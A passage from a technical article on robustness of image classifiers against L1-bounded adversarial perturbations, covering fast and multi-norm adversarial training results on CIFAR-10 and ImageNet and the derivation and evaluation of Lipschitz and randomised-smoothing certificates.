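The training budget is twice the test budget. With a test budget of 12, training at 12 gave 38.15% robust accuracy, training at 24 gave 50.27%, and training at 36 gave 48.10%. A larger training budget may help because the projection then sets fewer small changes to zero.

The table compares four of the methods tested on CIFAR-10. AutoPGD takes several steps, while FGSM-RS and N-FGSM are single-step methods first developed for L-infinity.

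| Training method | Accuracy under L1-AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 55.77% | 2.58 hours |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.27% | 0.67 hours |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 0.65 hours |
| FGSM-RS | 36.29% | 0.76 hours |

Fast-EG-l1 takes about a quarter of the time of AutoPGD but is 5.5 percentage points less accurate, so multi-step training is still better when time allows. The dense step also doesn't solve the problem for L0, where perturbations have to be sparse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l₀ Bounded Perturbations* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) reports catastrophic overfitting there too, because single-step attacks perturb poorly chosen locations.

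### Moving robustness from one norm to another

Briefly fine-tuning an existing robust network avoids most of the computation that L1 training requires. Croce and Hein started with a large L-infinity model that had 65.6% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 8.1% under L1 attacks. After three passes through the training data with L1 attacks, its accuracy under L1 attacks was 70.2%. On ImageNet, with an L1 budget of 255, one pass raised a transformer's L1 accuracy from 2.7% to 33.9%.

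Training a robust model against a second norm reduces its robustness in the first. L1 training lowered the large model's L-infinity accuracy from 65.6% to 33.9%. In the opposite direction, three passes of L-infinity training raised the small L1 model's L-infinity accuracy from 22.0% to 44.2% but cut its L1 accuracy from 60.3% to 25.4%.

L-infinity training seems to make a network easier to fine-tune for L1 robustness, even when its L1 accuracy is close to zero. When Croce and Hein started from an ordinary network instead of a robust one, fine-tuning against both norms did not give competitive results. This benefit would be hard to explain in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial problem, where the coordinates that resist one attacker are the ones the other can overturn.

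### Training against several norms at once

Several methods try to keep robustness in all three norms. They differ mainly in which perturbations they use:

- MAX runs an attack in each norm and trains on the one with the highest loss for each image.
- AVG runs the same three attacks and trains on all of them.
- MSD runs a single attack that tries a step in each norm at every iteration and keeps the one that raises the loss most.
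- SAT picks one of the three norms at random for each batch.
- E-AT uses either L1 or L-infinity for each batch and leaves out L2.

The table gives Croce and Hein's results for the PreAct ResNet-18 trained from scratch. They measured the times while fine-tuning the same network, and fine-tuning it against L-infinity alone took 151 seconds per pass.

| Method | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per pass |
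|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
| E-AT | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |
| SAT | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
| AVG | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |

All five methods reach a union accuracy of at least 40%, compared with 22.1% for the best model trained in one norm. The accuracy they lose is mostly against L1 attacks. MAX loses 10.9 percentage points of L1 accuracy relative to L1 training, but only 2.4 points of L-infinity accuracy relative to L-infinity training. The MAX model withstands L-infinity attacks on 45.7% of images and all three kinds of attack on 44.0%, so when it withstands L-infinity attacks on an image, it nearly always withstands the other two as well.

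E-AT can leave out L2 because the hull radius of 0.614 exceeds the usual L2 budget of 0.5. During fine-tuning, it trains more often on the norm in which the model is currently weaker. For example, if the model gets 60% of images wrong under L1 attacks and 40% wrong under L-infinity attacks, 60% of the batches use L1. Three passes of E-AT on the large L-infinity model raised its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%.

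A larger L2 budget removes this advantage. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) tested an L2 budget of 1.5, far outside the hull, with the other budgets unchanged. E-AT's union accuracy was then 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for MAX, which, unlike E-AT, trains on L2 perturbations.

RAMP, Jiang and Singh's method, is designed to keep a network from losing L-infinity robustness while it learns to resist L1 attacks. It attacks each image in both norms and trains on the worse of the two perturbations. For images that the network still gets right under the L-infinity attack, it also penalises differences between the network's outputs for the L1 and L-infinity versions. When training from scratch, RAMP also adds part of the weight update that ordinary training would make.

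At the standard budgets, training from scratch with RAMP gave a union accuracy of 44.6%, compared with 44.0% for MAX. This gap is too small to show a real difference, because results varied between runs by about 0.6 points. The gains were clearer in fine-tuning. On one larger CIFAR-10 network, union accuracy was 52.7% with RAMP and 47.9% with E-AT, and RAMP's best result on any network was 53.3%. On an ImageNet transformer, union accuracy was 29.1% with RAMP and 23.4% with E-AT, though RAMP's accuracy without an attack was 2.4 points lower.

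Progress since then has been small. *S2O* adds to RAMP a penalty on correlations between the network's weights. Union accuracy rose from 59.1% to 59.9% with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, and from 37.1% to 37.5% with budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 1.5 for L2. Both gains are about the size of the variation between runs that Jiang and Singh found at the standard budgets.

The word "union" can mean different things in different papers, which matters when comparing such results. *Generalist++* (2025), which trains against L-infinity and L2 but not L1, lists a union score of 55.67% for a ResNet-18. That is the average of the model's accuracies under the two attacks, 46.24% and 65.09%. The share of images the model classifies correctly under both attacks can't be higher than 46.24%.

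## How to prove that no L1-bounded attack succeeds at a point

If one attack fails on an image, another may still succeed, so the failure doesn't prove that the model is robust on that image. A proof requires a certificate, which is a calculation showing that no perturbation below a certain size, called the certified radius, can change the model's answer. For small models, researchers can find this radius by bounding how fast the model's scores change with the input. For large networks, they usually run the network on many noisy copies of the input and take the most common answer. In 2021, a method of this kind certified about 43% of CIFAR-10 images at an L1 radius of 3, far below the usual budget of 12.

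### Dividing the margin by the gradient

An attack can only give an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a model's answer. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a lower bound. Suppose a model gives each class j a score f_j(x), and class c has the highest score. The answer can't change from c to j until the margin f_c(x) − f_j(x) falls to zero.

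As the input moves in a straight line from x to x + δ, each unit of L1 change can lower the margin by at most the dual norm of the margin's gradient, which is its largest absolute coordinate. Let L be the highest value this norm takes anywhere within L1 distance R of x. A perturbation δ within that distance lowers the margin by at most L‖δ‖₁, so the answer can't change from c to j if ‖δ‖₁ is below

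min(R, (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L)

The certified radius is the smallest of these values over all the other classes. A function is L-Lipschitz if it changes by at most L per unit of distance, so this is a Lipschitz certificate.

Suppose the margin is 3 and L is 0.5 within a distance of 10. The certified radius is then 3/0.5 = 6. If the evaluator searches only within a distance of 4, L may fall to 0.4. The certified radius is then 4, not 3/0.4 = 7.5, because the gradient may be larger beyond that distance. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the certificate gives the exact L1 distance to the boundary.

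Finding L is the hard part for a neural network. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a formula for networks with one hidden layer, using the L2 norm, and noted that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. A single L for the whole input space is easier to find but gives much smaller radii, because a robust classifier's scores are nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between them, and a global L has to cover the sharpest change. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local bounds on L were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

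### Smoothing with uniform noise

Randomised smoothing does not require a bound on the network's gradients. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) improved the guarantee for L2. The method starts with any classifier f, called the base classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. This procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it, not to f.

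*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified networks, explains that smoothing also relies on a Lipschitz argument. The noise alone determines how fast the smoothed probabilities can change, so the proof works for a base network of any size.

For L1, the program can add an independent random number, drawn uniformly between −λ and λ, to each coordinate. Let p_k(x) be the probability that f gives label k to a noisy copy of x. The possible noisy copies of x fill a cube centred on x with sides of length 2λ, and those of x + δ fill the same cube shifted by δ. Where the cubes overlap, f receives the same inputs with the same probability density, so only the parts outside the overlap can make p_k(x) and p_k(x + δ) differ.

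A noisy copy of x lies outside the shifted cube if it is outside in at least one coordinate. For coordinate i, the probability is at most |δᵢ|/(2λ). The probability that this happens in at least one coordinate is no larger than the sum of these probabilities, so

|p_k(x + δ) − p_k(x)| ≤ (|δ₁| + … + |δ_d|)/(2λ) = ‖δ‖₁/(2λ)

Suppose the most common label has a probability p above 1/2. It keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) is less than p − 1/2, so the certified radius is

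R = 2λ(p − 1/2)

With λ = 5 and p = 0.9, R = 10 × 0.4 = 4. A perturbation with an L1 norm of 3.9 can lower p by at most 0.39, to 0.51, which is still a majority.

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), which introduced this certificate, notes that R can never exceed λ, so a radius of 12 with this formula requires noise of up to ±12 in each coordinate, although valid pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

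Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network with this kind of noise, so the program typically runs f on 100,000 noisy copies and calculates a lower bound on p that is correct with 99.9% probability. If f gives the same label to 90,000 of the copies, the lower bound is about 0.897, and the radius for λ = 5 is 3.97 instead of the 4 it would be if p were known to be 0.9. If the lower bound is 0.5 or less, the program abstains.

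### Laplace and Gaussian noise

Teng and colleagues' certificate uses Laplace noise, which makes small changes more likely than large ones. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists its radius as −b ln(2(1 − p)), where b sets the scale of the noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The Gaussian certificate is for L2, but it also holds for L1 because a perturbation's L2 norm is never larger than its L1 norm.

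The table compares the L1 radii when all three kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 2.89, which corresponds to λ = 5 for uniform noise and b = 2.04 for Laplace noise.

| p | Uniform | Laplace | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.50 | 1.41 | 1.95 |
| 0.90 | 4.00 | 3.29 | 3.70 |
| 0.99 | 4.90 | 7.99 | 6.72 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius at moderate values of p and the smallest when p is close to 1. But p also depends on how well the base classifier performs under each type of noise, so the formulas alone can't show which noise is best. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) compared CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on noisy images. At a radius of 1, uniform noise certified 59.4% of images and Teng and colleagues' method certified 38.8%. At a radius of 3, the figures were 29.2% and 7.1%.

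Hong and colleagues vary the amount of noise between coordinates, so that pixels that matter more to the classifier can receive less of it. If the noise in coordinate i is σᵢ times as wide, the certificate covers every perturbation with

|δ₁|/σ₁ + … + |δ_d|/σ_d ≤ R

This is a weighted L1 limit. The largest ordinary L1 ball inside it has radius R times the smallest σᵢ. If R = 4 and the multipliers σᵢ are 1 and 3, the L1 radius is 4, although the certificate also covers larger changes to the noisier coordinates.

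### An exact certificate without random sampling

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, found a way to calculate the smoothed probabilities exactly. Instead of adding noise to a coordinate, their method picks a random number s between 0 and 2λ. If s is below 1, it splits the valid range in two, and the program replaces the coordinate with the midpoint of the part that contains it. If s is 1 or more, the program replaces the coordinate with 0.5. For example, if s = 0.4, the values 0.3 and 0.35 both become 0.2, while 0.45 becomes 0.7. (This version requires λ to be at least 0.5. For smaller λ, the method splits the range in more places.)

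If an attacker changes coordinate i by δᵢ, the program's replacement value changes only if s falls between the old and new values. This happens with probability |δᵢ|/(2λ), so the Lipschitz bound is the same as for uniform noise. The probabilities can be added even if the random numbers for different coordinates aren't independent, so the program can draw one number for the whole image and obtain each coordinate's s by adding a fixed offset modulo 2λ.

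In an 8-bit image, every coordinate is a multiple of 1/255, so only 2λ × 255 values of the shared number give different results. With λ = 5, the program runs the base classifier on all 2,550 versions of the image and gets the exact share of votes for each label. The certificate has no statistical error, but it covers only altered images that are also 8-bit.

Knowing every label's exact share also lets us certify images on which no label has a majority. The radius is λ(p_A − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the largest and second-largest shares. With λ = 5 and shares of 0.45 and 0.25, the radius is 1.

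Sharing one random number between coordinates doesn't work with ordinary additive noise. Levine and Feizi give the example of a base classifier that checks whether the first coordinate exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Adding the same number to both coordinates leaves their difference unchanged. Moving the input from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4) therefore changes the probability of a "yes" from 1 to 0. The L1 distance between these inputs is 0.4, so with λ = 0.5 the bound would allow the probability to change by at most 0.4.

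Splitting also makes the images easier to classify when λ is large. With λ = 5, a noisy coordinate has a 90% chance of containing no information about the original value. Additive noise spreads these useless values between −4 and 5, whereas splitting sets them all to 0.5, so the base classifier has only one value to ignore.

### Using the valid range

An attacker who must keep the image valid has fewer options than the uniform-noise formula allows for. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, derived certificates that take the valid range of pixel values into account. They report significantly better certified L1 robustness without changing the classifier or the noise.

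The overlap of the two noise cubes shows how the valid range can help. *TSS* (2020) gives the exact share of one cube that lies inside the other:

(1 − |δ₁|/(2λ)) × … × (1 − |δ_d|/(2λ))

If this share is greater than 3/2 − p, the most common label keeps its majority. With λ = 5 and p = 0.9, the share has to stay above 0.6. Changing one coordinate by 4 lowers it to exactly 0.6, so the original radius is 4. But no image coordinate can change by more than 1. Changing four coordinates by 1 each leaves a share of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the attacker would have to change a fifth by about 0.86 to reach 0.6. Spreading the same total over more coordinates would leave a larger share, so the valid range raises the radius from 4 to about 4.86.

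### Certified accuracy over a data set

Each data point has its own certified radius. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of data points that the classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least ε. Suppose a smoothed classifier labels four images correctly, with radii of 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.4, and labels a fifth incorrectly, with a radius of 6. Its certified accuracy is 60% at ε = 1 and 40% at ε = 2. The fifth image never counts toward certified accuracy, because its certificate proves only that perturbations within that radius can't change the wrong label.

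The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, with the noise level λ in brackets. The second column is for additive uniform noise and the third is for their own method. The last column gives the ordinary accuracy of the classifier used for the third column.

| L1 radius | Additive uniform noise | Splitting noise | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.09% (0.87) | 72.25% (1.30) | 81.50% |
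| 1 | 60.36% (1.30) | 63.07% (2.17) | 77.85% |
| 2 | 47.08% (3.03) | 51.33% (5.20) | 67.98% |
| 3 | 38.55% (4.33) | 42.67% (5.20) | 57.16% |
| 4 | 27.12% (4.33) | 36.46% (6.06) | 54.96% |

Levine and Feizi tested 15 noise levels and two training methods, then chose the best classifier at each radius, so no single classifier achieves all the results in a column. More noise allows larger radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. The radius can't exceed λ, and the largest λ was 6.06, so none of these classifiers could certify any image at the usual budget of 12. Their method was faster than additive noise, taking 0.41 seconds per image at the highest noise level, while additive noise with 100,000 samples took 13.44 seconds.

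### The highest figures of 2026

Lin and colleagues report much higher certified accuracies for L1. With uniform noise, they report 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the figures are 71.6% and 49.9%. They did not train their base networks on noisy images.

These figures are estimates, not proofs. The method treats most of the network as linear near the original image, estimates how noise would affect the scores, and samples from the resulting distribution instead of running the network on noisy images. The statistical lower bound on p accounts for sampling error, but not for the difference between the approximation and the real network. The theory also covers only Gaussian noise and the L2 norm.

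Lin and colleagues' comparison suggests that the difference is large. When they took networks trained without noise and ran them directly on images with uniform noise, they could certify only 10.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, about the same as guessing among ten classes. If the approximation gave accurate probabilities, the two methods should certify similar shares. A linear approximation is also least reliable for large changes, and a radius of 3 requires uniform noise of at least ±3.

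In the same comparison, uniform noise with noise training and direct sampling certified 48.2% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1 and 30.8% at a radius of 3. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) says that L1 certification has looser bounds, requires more computation and has less mature tools than L2 and L-infinity certification.

### How many certificates may be wrong

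Certificates based on random sampling typically allow up to a 0.1% chance of error per data point, according to *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still uses this setting. Over 10,000 images, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. This adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the expected certified accuracy, which hardly matters when comparing models.

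The allowance matters more if every certificate has to be correct. If errors occurred independently at the full 0.1% rate, the chance of having none among 10,000 images would be about 1 in 22,000. To keep the chance of any error below 0.1%, the evaluator can divide the allowance by 10,000, giving each image an allowance of one in ten million. In the example with 90,000 matching labels out of 100,000, this reduces the radius only slightly, from about 3.97 to 3.95.

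Floating-point rounding errors can also produce false certificates, and drawing more samples doesn't remove them. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed a case in which smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example existed at a distance of 0.8. They also produced false certificates for CIFAR-10. Their corrected procedure is almost as fast as the usual method for 8-bit images and needs only a source of fair coin flips. The two methods gave very similar results on the classifiers tested, so the problem may be rare in practice.

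### Combining certificates with attacks

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, apart from the small error allowance, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Suppose an evaluator certifies 430 of 1,000 images at ε = 3, and the model still labels 580 correctly after every attack the evaluator tries. Its robust accuracy is between 43% and 58%. The 150 images that withstood the attacks but weren't certified are undecided until someone finds a better attack or a better certificate. If an attack succeeds inside a certified radius, the certificate is wrong, perhaps because of a programming mistake, rounding or sampling error.

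Both figures must describe the same model, on the same images and under the same limit. A smoothed classifier and its base network are different models, so a δ that changes the base network's answer for x + δ may not change the most common answer over the noisy copies. An evaluator has to attack the smoothed classifier itself, which is slow. At 0.41 seconds per prediction, the 5,000 queries of the L1 Square Attack would take about 34 minutes for one image.

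Figures from different models can sometimes prove which model is more robust, although they can't bound either model's robust accuracy from both sides. At an L1 budget of 4, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Shirian and colleagues attacked has a robust accuracy of at most 3.8%. Levine and Feizi's best classifier with additive uniform noise has a certified accuracy of about 27% at the same budget. Better attacks or certificates could change both figures, but not the order of the two models.
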